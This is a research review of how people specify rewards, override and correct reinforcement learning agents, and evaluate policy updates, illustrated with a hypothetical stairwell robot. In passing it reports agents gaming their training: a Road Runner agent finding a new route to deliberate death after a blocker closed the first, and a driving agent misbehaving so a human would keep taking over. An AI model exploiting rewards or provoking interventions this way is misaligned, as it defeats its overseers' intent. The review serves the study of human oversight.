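Rani and colleagues conclude that people can specify rewards about as well as goals, although people did much better with rewards in the main study. When specifying goals, they often included facts that were true only partway through the video. If a goal requires both "the robot is holding the suitcase" and "the suitcase is at the drop-off point" to be true at the end, no behaviour can satisfy it. Including both facts in a reward grid can be harmless, because the agent can earn points for picking up the suitcase and more points for putting it down. The advantage of rewards disappeared once the videos made it clear which facts had stopped being true.

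The scoring also favoured rewards, because many different reward grids lead to the same behaviour and so there were more ways to be right. Under the paper's formal definition, even a grid of zeros is correct, since it makes every behaviour equally good. Four of the 21 correct rewards also allowed behaviour other than the one in the video. Without those four, rewards still lead 17 to 8. The follow-ups are too small to show that the two methods are equal, since with 15 answers for each method, a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily be missed.

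Rani and colleagues also infer from the second follow-up that including actions had helped people write rewards, but their figures don't support this well. People wrote correct rewards more often without actions (67%) than with them in the main study (47%), and the two experiments covered different tasks.

People strongly preferred goals. In the main writing study, 87% found goals easier to specify. Writing rewards took about 80% longer and required more mental effort (rated 12.7 out of 20, against 9.4 for goals). Participants also seem to have rated their own performance higher with goals, even though they made more mistakes with them. People may therefore give worse instructions through an interface they like and feel confident using.

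The prediction results suggest that people can read a simple reward. Participants chose the correct video out of three more than 90% of the time with either format, compared with a third of the time for guessing. But they read short, correct specifications in settings with no random events, and the experiment didn't test whether they could find and fix a mistake in a reward.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

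People who had to specify a full decision process did badly in one study, while people who wrote numerical rewards did fairly well in the other. In the reward study, Rani and colleagues put every relevant fact and action into the grid in advance (six or seven facts and four or five actions for each task), so participants could not omit any. Nearly half of those who failed with the full interface had omitted a relevant fact or action. Their failure shows how hard it is to describe the robot's world, but it is weak evidence of whether people can choose rewards.

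The studies also set different standards. Participants in the reward study saw the exact behaviour they had to produce, in a fixed setting. Ayalew and colleagues gave people written tasks, and if a task had random elements, a program had to succeed from five random starting points. A goal or reward that worked in only one layout could have failed this test.

Both studies found that users setting goals mistakenly described the steps along the way. This is probably how people naturally explain a task. A designer could accommodate this by letting users list intermediate steps in order and turning them into a suitable reward, rather than asking only for the final state.

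The stairwell robot's designers have already supplied its states and actions, so a caretaker correcting it would be spared the hardest part of the full interface. However, nobody will show the caretaker a video of the right behaviour, and the building changes from day to day, so their success rate would probably be lower than the roughly two-thirds in the follow-ups on rewards.

### Setting a goal for one situation

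People may find it easier to set a goal for a single situation than for a whole task. In Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's Super Mario experiment, participants set goals for single situations, and 12 of 13 got the character to the end of the level. Menus let them set the features that describe a situation, the action to take there and the goal to pursue. They could not write a numerical reward or add a feature that the designers had left out.

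The features included the contents of a 3-by-3 grid around the character and the distance to the nearest enemy. There were ten actions, and the goals included killing an enemy and making progress to the right. The chosen goal was the only source of reward while the character practised, so people didn't have to balance it against other rewards. After the first few steps of practice, the character mostly followed its old policy but acted at random 20% of the time, and this share rose by 5 percentage points after every failure.

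Each repair applied wherever the chosen features matched. If a participant described a situation only by the enemy's position, the repair changed what the character did whenever an enemy was in that position, whatever the ground looked like. Participants themselves had to choose features that covered the fault and little else.

Besides running into enemies under coins, the character hit a platform overhead when it tried to jump onto an enemy, and it jumped in circles near an enemy trapped beside a pipe. The participant who failed to complete the level could not fix the circling. According to Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, some people could not make certain changes because the set of features was limited and the system pursued a goal for only a short time. Crowdworkers judging the safety of hints had the same problem, because their menus also lacked some of the distinctions they needed.

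Most participants stressed the importance of pausing at the exact frame where the character began to go wrong. For the stairwell robot, that frame is the fork, several moves before any fall. A caretaker could easily attach the repair to the top stair instead.

### People with training also struggle

Choosing rewards is hard even for people who train agents professionally. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) gave 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions and asked which in each pair would train the better agent. The setting was a 4-by-4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its aim was to spend as little time hungry as possible.

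Participants saw a ranking of 12 recorded runs, described as the work of an expert on the task, and chose the reward function that best matched it. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the better one 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. The 55% figure is less bad than it sounds because each participant made only four choices. Someone with a true success rate of 65% would get two or fewer right about 44% of the time. The overall rate is better evidence, and it is unimpressive for people who had all done research in the field.

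The researchers then showed participants a number called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It measures how far a reward function ranks behaviour in the same order as a person. Take every pair of runs that the person has compared. Let P be the number of pairs that the reward puts in the same order as the person and Q the number it puts in the opposite order. Let X₀ be the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is

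σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, it is simply (P − Q) / (P + Q).

Suppose the stairwell robot's caretaker ranks four outcomes from best to worst: taking the long route, staying on the charger, taking the short route at its true fall risk of 0.20, and falling for certain. The table gives each outcome's score under three penalties for falling.

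| Penalty for a fall | Long route | Stay on charger | Short route, risk 0.20 | Certain fall | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 5 | −3 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −18 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −43 | 1 |

With a penalty of 10, the reward ranks the short route above both the long route and the charger. This puts two of the six pairs of outcomes in the wrong order, so the coefficient is (4 − 2) / 6. A penalty of 25 corrects one pair, and a penalty of 50 corrects both.

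A penalty of 250 would also score 1, even though it makes the robot avoid the ramp, where the risk is only 0.03. The caretaker's ranking contains no run on the ramp, so the coefficient doesn't reflect the mistake. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking a varied set of runs for this reason. They also prove that adding potential-based rewards doesn't change the coefficient when the compared runs share the same distribution of starting states. This is useful because such rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

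The coefficient measures how good the reward is, assuming the probabilities are correct. If the calculation used the robot's learned risk of 0.02, the short route would score 6 under a penalty of 50, and the coefficient would fall to 0.33. A caretaker might then raise the penalty even though it was already right.

Participants chose the better reward 93% of the time when they saw the coefficient, and 95% when they also saw a plot comparing the two rankings. Their reported workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. However, the researchers had produced the "expert" ranking from the same measure they later used to judge the trained agents. Participants could do well by picking the reward with the higher coefficient, because the coefficient was based on a ranking without errors. A real expert would make some mistakes and would need time to rank the runs.

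### Tuning the weights by hand

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) recruited 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must touch down on a pad. Participants watched 15 pairs of clips, and one of the researchers had marked the better landing in each pair. After every change to the weights, participants saw the total reward each clip would receive. Six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient.

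This is one of the few experiments to combine a display with editing, though it showed the effects of a reward rather than an agent's learned estimates. Agents trained on the final weights from the group that saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the group that didn't see it (p = 0.042).

Results varied widely within both groups. For the five people without the coefficient, the mean and standard error were both 0.20. Apart from rounding, this is possible only if one person's weights produced an agent that always landed on the pad and the other four people's weights produced agents that never did. The standard error in the other group was 0.18. The p-value comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08, so the benefit of the coefficient is plausible but uncertain.

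Both groups made many adjustments to the weights, averaging 44 with the coefficient and 50 without it. The control group could have worked out how many pairs their weights put in the right order, because the display showed both totals for each pair. If the coefficient did help, it did so by summarizing information that was already on the screen.

Muslimani and colleagues then replaced hand-tuning with a reward model, which they trained on 148 comparisons by one person to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. Agents trained on the learned weights landed on the pad 70% of the time. This was about as often as agents trained on weights hand-tuned with the coefficient, and significantly more often than those trained on weights hand-tuned without it. Agents trained on the standard Lunar Lander reward, which other engineers had designed, landed on the pad 100% of the time.

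In this task, judging pairs of clips worked at least as well as editing weights. The smooth coefficient limits the influence of any comparison that strongly contradicts the model, which protects the model from careless answers. But a correct answer about an unusual danger could contradict the model just as strongly, and so have little or no effect.

### Writing a reward for one place at a time

Setting rewards is difficult partly because a single set of numbers has to work in every environment. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and used software to combine them.

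The stairwell robot shows why this could help. At the stairs, the detour adds 4 steps and the true risk is 0.20, so any penalty above 20 makes the robot take the detour. At the ramp, the detour also adds 4 steps but the risk is 0.03, so any penalty below about 133 lets the robot use the ramp. A caretaker thinking only about the stairs might choose 250, which would also make the robot avoid the ramp unnecessarily. One thinking only about the ramp might choose 10, which would let the robot take the stairs despite the higher risk.

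The software treats each number as evidence about a true reward that the person has in mind but can't write down. It assumes that the person tends to choose numbers that lead to good behaviour in the environment in front of them. If θ is a candidate for the true reward, w the reward the person wrote and ξ_w the path that w produces, the probability of writing w is proportional to

exp(β · R(ξ_w; θ))

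R(ξ_w; θ) is the score of that path under the candidate, and β represents how reliable the person is. The software scales each of these probabilities to account for the other rewards the person could have written, then multiplies them across all the environments. The 250 then counts as evidence that the robot should avoid the stairs, and the 10 as evidence that it should use the ramp. Penalties between 20 and 133 fit both pieces of evidence. The robot plans with the average of the likely rewards.

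Ratner and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirty workers set rewards for paths across coloured grids, and 60 set them for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. The workers adjusted the reward weights with sliders and could see the resulting path. Each worker did the task twice, once with a separate reward for each environment and once with a single reward for all of them.

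Setting separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret (reward lost compared with the best path) in environments the workers hadn't seen. The workers also found the method much easier. Everyone in the grid study used separate rewards first, but the researchers varied the order in the arm study and found much the same result.

In further experiments with the grid tasks, the advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, people had to balance all five each time, and the two methods performed about equally. They also performed similarly with only two features, because the choices were easy with either method. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

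Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path they had to produce, as Rani and colleagues did with their videos. These results therefore measure how well people can turn known behaviour into numbers. Someone who believed the short route was safe would write a reward that favours it, and the software would treat that reward as evidence for the stairs.

### Adjusting behaviour instead of rewards

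A user might care only about how the agent carries out its task, such as how fast it moves. *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots* (Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues, 2024) presents ACORD, which gives people controls for chosen features of behaviour while the trained policy completes the task. Moving a control changes an input to the policy, so the agent responds without further training, and its reward and learned values do not change.

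The agent learns to respond to the controls during training, before anyone uses it. The software sets each control k to a random value between 0 and 1 and changes it partway through the task. A second neural network estimates k from the relevant feature, such as the robot's speed, and the agent receives a reward of −log |D − k|, where D is the estimate. If the control is set to 0.8, an estimate of 0.7 gives a reward of about 2.3 and an estimate of 0.3 gives about 0.7, so the agent learns to make its speed reflect the setting. The agent receives this reward only while it makes progress, and it loses points for stalling or failing.

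In the user study, 23 non-experts sat beside a robot arm as it painted a heart or a house. With ACORD, they could change the brush's angle and its height, which affected the width of the stroke. For comparison, they also chose from six fixed styles and used a version of shared autonomy, in which a person steers and the robot assists. With ACORD, 82% agreed that they had control, compared with 73% for shared autonomy and 30% for the fixed styles. Most (83%) preferred ACORD to the fixed styles.

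Painting suits this method because no stroke is wrong. The study measured control and preference, not whether people could correct a mistake. Sheidlower and colleagues tested failure separately, using a simulated two-legged walker whose speed and posture could vary. It avoided crashing about 94% of the time across many settings. Penalties during training make failure less likely but don't rule it out, and a user can't tell from the control which settings are riskier.

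The designer also has to choose the controls before training. A caretaker with a speed control could slow the stairwell robot as it passed the top stair, but could send it the long way round only if the designer had added a control for its distance from open edges.

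## Do people override the right decisions, and what should the agent learn from it?

A caretaker can grab the stairwell robot at the fork whether or not its designer supplied a suitable control. This override doesn't change the stored estimate, but a system can record the override and learn from it. One correction could then prevent many later mistakes if the caretaker was right, but if the caretaker was wrong, the robot learns that mistake.

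*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used three Atari video games to test Abel and colleagues' proposal to train a classifier on a person's decisions to block an agent. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The system saved each state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and permanently replaced the person.

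The researchers had to invent catastrophes for the agent to avoid: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting its own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. The agent could avoid each one at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Two of the researchers served as overseers, and they neither saw nor edited the agent's estimates.

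In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, the agent still died, but the rate fell from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed badly. An agent can score more points in this game by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for its pursuer to kill it. The researchers who designed the experiment then spent 20 minutes correcting their own mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

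Some agents received the penalty but had no Blocker after the human left, and they never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the agent learned to avoid the bottom of the screen but sometimes forgot this with further training. It stopped attempting catastrophes entirely only when the researchers switched off learning and made it always take its top-rated action. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs the Blocker permanently.

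### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time required as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, a human had to watch for about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempted catastrophes). The total was low only because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay away, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where agents are slow to reach all the dangerous ledges, the researchers estimate at least a year.

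As an agent becomes safer, examples of its remaining mistakes take more effort to collect. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their method would not scale to more complex environments without changes, such as calling the person only when the agent nears danger or enters an unfamiliar situation. The stairwell robot takes the short route every day, so its caretaker would soon have plenty of examples, but collecting several examples of a hazard the robot met once a year would take years.

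### How good are people's corrections?

Most supervision is harder than spotting a paddle near the bottom of a screen. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm while it learned three pick-and-place tasks. The supervisors, all familiar with remotely controlled robots, watched two camera views and took over with a hand controller when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. The data cover about 2,000 attempts.

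To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a separate reference agent for each task. They used its critic, which estimates Q-values, to compare each action a person chose with the one the robot would have taken. The person's action scored higher in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The low end of that range is little better than chance, even though the robot was still learning.

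Here, a "better" action is one that leads to a faster finish. The only reward came from completing the task, so an action that leads to success in n steps is worth about γⁿ. This value does not measure danger. The critic's values are also learned estimates and could be wrong, particularly about methods that the reference agent rarely used.

Comparing single actions may also underestimate the value of the corrections. One small arm movement seldom matters much, so the two actions being compared often have nearly equal values, and a small error in the critic's estimates can reverse their order. A correction could help as a whole even if many of its individual movements score no better than the robot's.

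Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore also scored each correction as a whole, dividing how much closer the robot got to its goal by the number of steps the person used. If the robot is 40 steps from finishing and a person steers it for 10 steps, leaving 34, the score is 6/10, or 0.6. The reference agent would score about 1. People scored below 1 in 83% of corrections, and in 30.1% they left the robot further from its goal.

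The same people may be better at the task than these figures suggest. On another measure, the researchers compared how long the robot would take to finish after a given action with how long it would take after the best one. The average ratio was 3.16 for corrections but 1.91 for demonstrations, in which a person does the whole task. Someone who takes over has to start from whatever awkward position the robot has reached. (Averages of this kind can also exaggerate mistakes near the goal. Two steps from finishing, an action that wastes four steps already gives a ratio of 3.)

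People also took over late. The value of the robot's latest action hardly differed between moments when they intervened and moments when they didn't. The robot's progress over the previous nine steps was a better predictor. In the model that best fitted the data, a takeover became likely once the estimated value had fallen by more than 0.158 over that period. Even this model was a weak predictor, since only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted on new data happened. But if people do react to several bad steps in a row, an algorithm that penalizes only the last action will often penalize the wrong one.

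### Turning a takeover into values

Proxy Value Propagation, the method that labels the person's action +1 and the robot's replaced action −1, relies heavily on each takeover being right. It replays recorded takeovers and adjusts the Q-values to reduce

(Q(s, a_person) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_robot) + 1)²

For every move carried out, by the person or the robot, it also adjusts the Q-value towards γ times the best value in the next state. This update has no reward term, so the agent learns what is good and bad only from the person.

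Suppose all the stairwell robot's values start at 0, γ is 0.99 and each update moves a value a tenth of the way to its target. The robot heads for the short route, and the caretaker takes over and steers it the long way. One update raises the long route's value from 0 to 0.1 and lowers the short route's from 0 to −0.1, so the robot already prefers the long route. When the algorithm next replays the move that brought the robot to the fork, the target is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, and that move's value rises from 0 to about 0.01. Further updates raise the values of earlier moves along the corridor. The −0.1 doesn't spread to those moves, because each target uses only the value of the best action in the next state.

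*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* reports tests on a driving simulator in which people used a keyboard to take over. The trained agent reached its destination in 86% of test drives with the step of spreading the values, and in 22% without it. The table compares the full method with two standard algorithms that learned from a hand-written reward, and with a person driving throughout.

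| Driver | Training steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy Value Propagation | 40,000 | 77 | 0.90 | 86% |
| TD3 (reward only) | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 0.47 | 70% |
| SAC (reward only) | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.73 | 82% |
| Person | – | 39 | 0.39 | 97% |

Human supervision made training far safer and faster, though people were in control for 37% of the steps. But the finished agent crashed nearly twice as often per test drive as TD3, perhaps partly because it completed more drives and so met more traffic. With a steering wheel instead of the keyboard, it crashed 1.54 times per drive.

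Five college students, all with driving licences and video game experience, rated the method against three others that learn from takeovers. On five-point scales, they gave it 4.8 for following their intentions, 4.8 for performance and 4.7 for low stress. The next best method scored 4.0, 3.7 and 4.5. The difference in stress is too small to mean much with only five raters. The method's agent also steered without random variation, which the students found easier to supervise, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the +1 and −1 labels.

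### When the override was a mistake

Suppose the caretaker also takes over at the ramp, where the robot's risk estimate of 0.03 is accurate, and steers the robot through the four-step detour. The update is the same as at the stairs. The detour's value moves towards +1 and the ramp's towards −1, although the ramp was the better choice. The method ignores rewards, so the wasted steps don't lower the detour's value.

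Occasional mistakes matter less if the caretaker is usually right at the same place. Suppose a share m of takeovers at a fork with two routes favours the better route. The labels then pull that route's value towards their average, m × 1 + (1 − m) × (−1) = 2m − 1, and pull the worse route's value towards the opposite. Treating the lowest and highest figures from the robot-arm study as values of m gives averages of 0.04 and 0.40 for the better route. Both are positive, so the better route ends up with the higher value after enough takeovers, but chance can reverse the order when there are few. After 11 takeovers, the worse route would be ahead about 45% of the time at the lower figure and 8% at the higher one.

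This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. A caretaker who wrongly believes the ramp is dangerous will make the same mistake every time, and more data will only make the robot more certain of it. If two caretakers disagree, their labels partly cancel out, and the robot ends up with values near 0 that reflect neither view. An engineer could remove one person's labels only if the system had recorded who made each label.

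The method assumes that people always demonstrate desired actions, which its creators list as a limitation. They also prove a bound on mistakes during supervised training. Let κ be the share of steps at which the person lets an undesired action through, ε the error rate of the person's own actions, and ψ the share of steps under human control. The rate of undesired actions is at most κ + εψ. With κ at 0.01, ε at 0.05 and ψ at 0.37, that is 2.85% of steps. The bound does not cover what the agent does alone afterwards.

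Driving probably suits this method better than controlling a robot arm. The students drove well with a keyboard, and most adults know what a car should do next. Someone moving a gripper with a hand controller may know that the robot is stuck but be unable to free it efficiently.

### Corrections as soft guidance

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat corrections as hints about where to explore. Corrections are slow and may follow a different plan from the robot's. If the robot has half learned to grasp a cup from the left and a person keeps grasping it from the right, copying both can leave it with a muddle of the two. In the recorded data, the fully trained robot's own actions had values at least as high as the person's in the same states.

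The Q-OIL algorithm adds a small bonus (0.025 in the simulations) to the reward for each step under human control. The bonus has less influence as takeovers become rarer, and the task reward then determines what the robot does. Q-OIL also gives a small weight to copying the person's actions directly.

A simple bonus creates a perverse incentive. If people reward the robot by rescuing it, the moves that got it into trouble start to look valuable too. In a test on a small grid, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited and the agent got stuck. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. One learns from the task reward alone, and the other sets its target as

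reward + bonus + γ × (the task critic's value for the next state)

The robot chooses actions using the second critic. The bonus raises the value of the step where the person intervened but cannot raise the value of earlier steps.

Proxy Value Propagation reports the same problem with a reward of +1 for every human action. The agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would stay in control. The final method still spreads value back to earlier steps, and performs better because of it. It probably avoids the problem because its +1 is a target for the total value, whereas a reward adds up with every step. An agent that acts as the person would have acted already has a value near 1, so it gains nothing by waiting for the person to take over.

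Four people tested Q-OIL and five alternatives on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL had the highest success rates with the fewest interventions. On a physical robot arm with a single supervisor, its success rates were 10–50% higher than those of other methods. Neither test with human supervisors included Proxy Value Propagation, but Q-OIL beat that method in simulations where a program made deliberately imperfect corrections. When the program's corrections were perfect, most of the methods did well.

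Soft guidance suits a robot learning to pick up a cup, because the robot can eventually learn from the task reward that advice was bad, but it is a poor fit for the stairwell robot. At its mistaken fall risk of 0.02, the stairwell robot values the short route at 6 and the long route at 3, so a bonus would have to exceed 3 to change its choice. Even then, the bonus would fade as the caretaker intervened less, so it has the same weakness as advice that expires.

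### Knowing when to take over

Better overrides would improve all of these methods. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) describes the decision to take over as a trade-off. Taking over incurs a fixed penalty and puts the person in charge for a set number of steps, so it is worthwhile only if the person would outperform the agent by more than the penalty. At the stairs, the long route is worth 3 and the short route is actually worth −3, so the caretaker should step in if the penalty is less than 6. At the ramp, the robot already chooses correctly, so taking over would be wrong even with no penalty.

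To judge this, a person has to know where the agent is weak. Menkes and colleagues tested whether watching a short summary of the agent's past behaviour helps. Their agent drove well in three of the four lanes of a simulated motorway, but in the leftmost lane it could only accelerate or only brake. A search algorithm picked five recorded drives as the summary. It scored each candidate summary by training a model on its drives and measuring how well the model predicted the agent's actions elsewhere.

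The 160 participants saw either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary. They then viewed pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in each pair where they would take over. Five of the ten questions had a correct answer, because in one of the scenes the agent was about to drive badly. People who had seen the high-scoring summary did significantly better (p = 0.02).

This supports choosing the examples carefully, but every group saw a summary, so it doesn't show that a summary is better than none. People also had to choose one scene from each pair, so the test couldn't detect someone who takes over far too often. Nobody had to react while the car was moving. In an earlier pilot, a summary that contained a crash led people to associate the agent with crashes, whatever its speed or lane changes. A caretaker who watches a clip of the robot falling might likewise begin to stop it everywhere.

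### Noticing that a risk score is wrong

None of these supervisors saw a risk estimate. The best evidence on whether people override a wrong one comes from a field study outside reinforcement learning, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk, which they used to help decide whether to investigate. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from the home at 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

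The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros in place of a family's real records, so staff had seen wrong scores. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done.

Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. For scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference in investigation rates only in the highest range. When the tool required an investigation, staff carried one out in 66% of cases overall and in 57% of those where the requirement was an error.

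A second analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), controlled for the type of allegation, the month and the member of staff. It again found that staff often overrode wrong scores, though they tended slightly to follow the tool where disagreeing required a supervisor. It estimated that the odds of staff investigating roughly doubled when the tool wrongly called for an investigation, but the 95% interval ran from no effect to about four times the odds.

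Fogliato and colleagues warn that the fault was not random. A false zero changes the score only if the family has a record, and staff could see that record elsewhere. In the second analysis, calls with scores that were too low had about 70% higher odds of investigation than correctly scored calls with the same true risk. If staff had simply recognized the error and corrected for it, the odds should have been equal. The families with scores that were too low probably differed in other ways that made staff more likely to investigate. Staff may also have relied on the phone call and the records without noticing that the score was wrong.

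They had several advantages that a robot's supervisor may lack. Many had done the job before the tool arrived, so they knew how to judge a case without it. They could also listen to the caller, look through hundreds of items of data and take time to think. The caretaker would need similar information, such as a log of falls on the stairs, and time to consult it. The overseers in the Atari experiment spent only 0.8 seconds on each observation.

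In sequential control, each decision also affects the next. A call worker who wrongly trusts one score can still judge the next call on its merits, but if the caretaker wrongly trusts the robot's estimate at the fork, the robot will be inside the passage, one move from the top stair, at the next decision.

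## How can people find out what is wrong and whether their correction worked?

Grabbing the stairwell robot at the fork prevents one bad trip, but it doesn't show the caretaker what the robot has misunderstood. If the caretaker changes the wrong number, the robot may make new mistakes elsewhere, which the caretaker would then have to notice and undo. Researchers have studied these steps mainly in experiments where people gave feedback, such as demonstrations, corrected actions and typed comments, but didn't directly change a stored risk estimate or reward weight.

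### A robot that names what it is unsure of

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot does part of the diagnosis. A person demonstrates a task by guiding the robot's arm, and the robot infers how much weight its reward should give to each feature, such as the distance to a laptop. If the arm passes the laptop at many different distances across the demonstrations, the robot can't tell from them alone whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on something else.

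The method looks for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. Suppose the caretaker guides the stairwell robot through the passage three times, keeping it 95, 100 and 105 centimetres from a glass cabinet but 20, 90 and 160 centimetres from the top stair. The sample variances are 25 and 4,900 square centimetres, which suggests the caretaker was watching the cabinet but not the stair. Because some features naturally vary more than others, the software compares each variance with those from simulated demonstrations that either optimised the feature or ignored it. A language model first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant, since those vary widely too. The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

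This check would miss a consistent mistake. If the caretaker passed the top stair at 20 centimetres every time, the variance would be zero and the software would treat the distance as deliberate. The method also doesn't check risk estimates, so it would not flag the stairwell robot's 0.02.

In the user study, 12 people guided a physical robot arm carrying a mug. They had to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out its current plan, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. The researchers scored the robot's preferred paths under the true reward, on a scale where the best and worst available paths differ by 1.

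| Before the demonstration | Change in recovered reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The explanation led to a small but statistically significant improvement in rewards (p < 0.001). It did not significantly reduce overall workload or mental effort. Some people liked watching the robot because they then had a specific path to repair.

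The gain also depended on how the software interpreted the demonstrations. After an explanation, it gave the named feature more influence and the others less, on the assumption that people had concentrated on that feature. Without this adjustment, demonstrations given after an explanation changed the recovered reward by −0.017, about as much as the other demonstrations did. When Merker and colleagues applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation may therefore have helped mainly by indicating to the software what people were trying to show. It also affected the demonstrations themselves, since people controlled the unnamed features less tightly. Those who had only watched the robot often focused on the wrong feature.

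The explanation's wording was ambiguous. When the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people moved the mug far away from it, while others brought the mug closer to demonstrate a safe working distance. The researchers chose the feature in advance, so the explanation always named the right one. They tested automatic detection only in simulation, so the study doesn't show how people respond to a wrong diagnosis.

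### Comparing the agent before and after

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested four ways of telling people that an agent had changed, and analysed results from 280 participants. The agent collected coloured balls on a small grid while avoiding lava. Participants knew the scoring rules, such as gaining 4 points for a blue ball and losing 3 for entering lava. They marked moves they disagreed with and supplied better ones. The software then replaced the agent's policy with whichever ready-made alternative agreed most often with the corrections so far, rather than having the agent learn from them. Each person completed five rounds.

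One group was only told that the agent had changed, and had to accept every update. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. They saw the policies on the board where they had given feedback, on a random board, or on a "salient-contrast" board. For the last of these, the software looked for the board where the two policies' scores differed most. If the old and new policies scored 5 and 6 on one board but 7 and 1 on another, it would choose the second.

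Solomon and colleagues judged each choice by the policies' average scores across 18 boards. When an update had made the agent worse, people who saw salient contrasts chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the feedback board again. The percentages and the reported test statistic are consistent with 56 correct choices out of 77 and 29 out of 69, so participants saw only about one harmful update each. For helpful updates, the two groups did about equally well.

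People were better at judging whether the correction had worked on the feedback board when they saw that board again. For helpful updates, they chose the better policy for that board 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people shown salient contrasts. They also felt they could see more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent. A replay at the fork would show the caretaker that the robot now avoids the stairs, but it wouldn't show them anything about the ramp.

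A salient contrast can also mislead. Suppose the caretaker raises the penalty for a fall from 50 to 250. Under the true risks and the original penalty, the robot gains 6 at the stairs by taking the long route but loses 2.5 at each ramp by making an unnecessary detour. The software would show the stairs, because the gap is largest there. In a building with one stairwell and three ramps, all visited equally often, the change lowers the total by 1.5, but the caretaker would see only the improvement. Showing the largest gain and the largest loss together would avoid this.

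The software also needs correct scores to choose the board. The game had known rules, but the stairwell robot would have to rely on its own mistaken estimate of fall risk.

### Do people assume that their feedback helped?

Solomon and colleagues argue that people tend to assume an update is an improvement. They had warned participants that updates could make the agent worse, yet people who saw the feedback board again still accepted 58% of the harmful ones. This fits their argument, but the harmful updates may also have looked better on that board, because the software had picked each new policy for agreeing with the participant's corrections. The experiment doesn't show what people would have chosen without evidence, because the group that saw no comparison could not reject updates.

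A cleaner test uses a system that never changes. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three such experiments, all outside reinforcement learning. In the first, 107 people checked the output of a simulated face detector that was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds. Some thought it was learning from their answers, and others thought their answers were only for quality control. On average, people rated the detector as less accurate in the last round than in the first. Believing that it was learning made no significant difference.

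The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Its accuracy was also constant, but this time people thought it improved. People who had no reason to think the program was using their answers perceived the same improvement, so a belief in the value of their own feedback can't explain the result.

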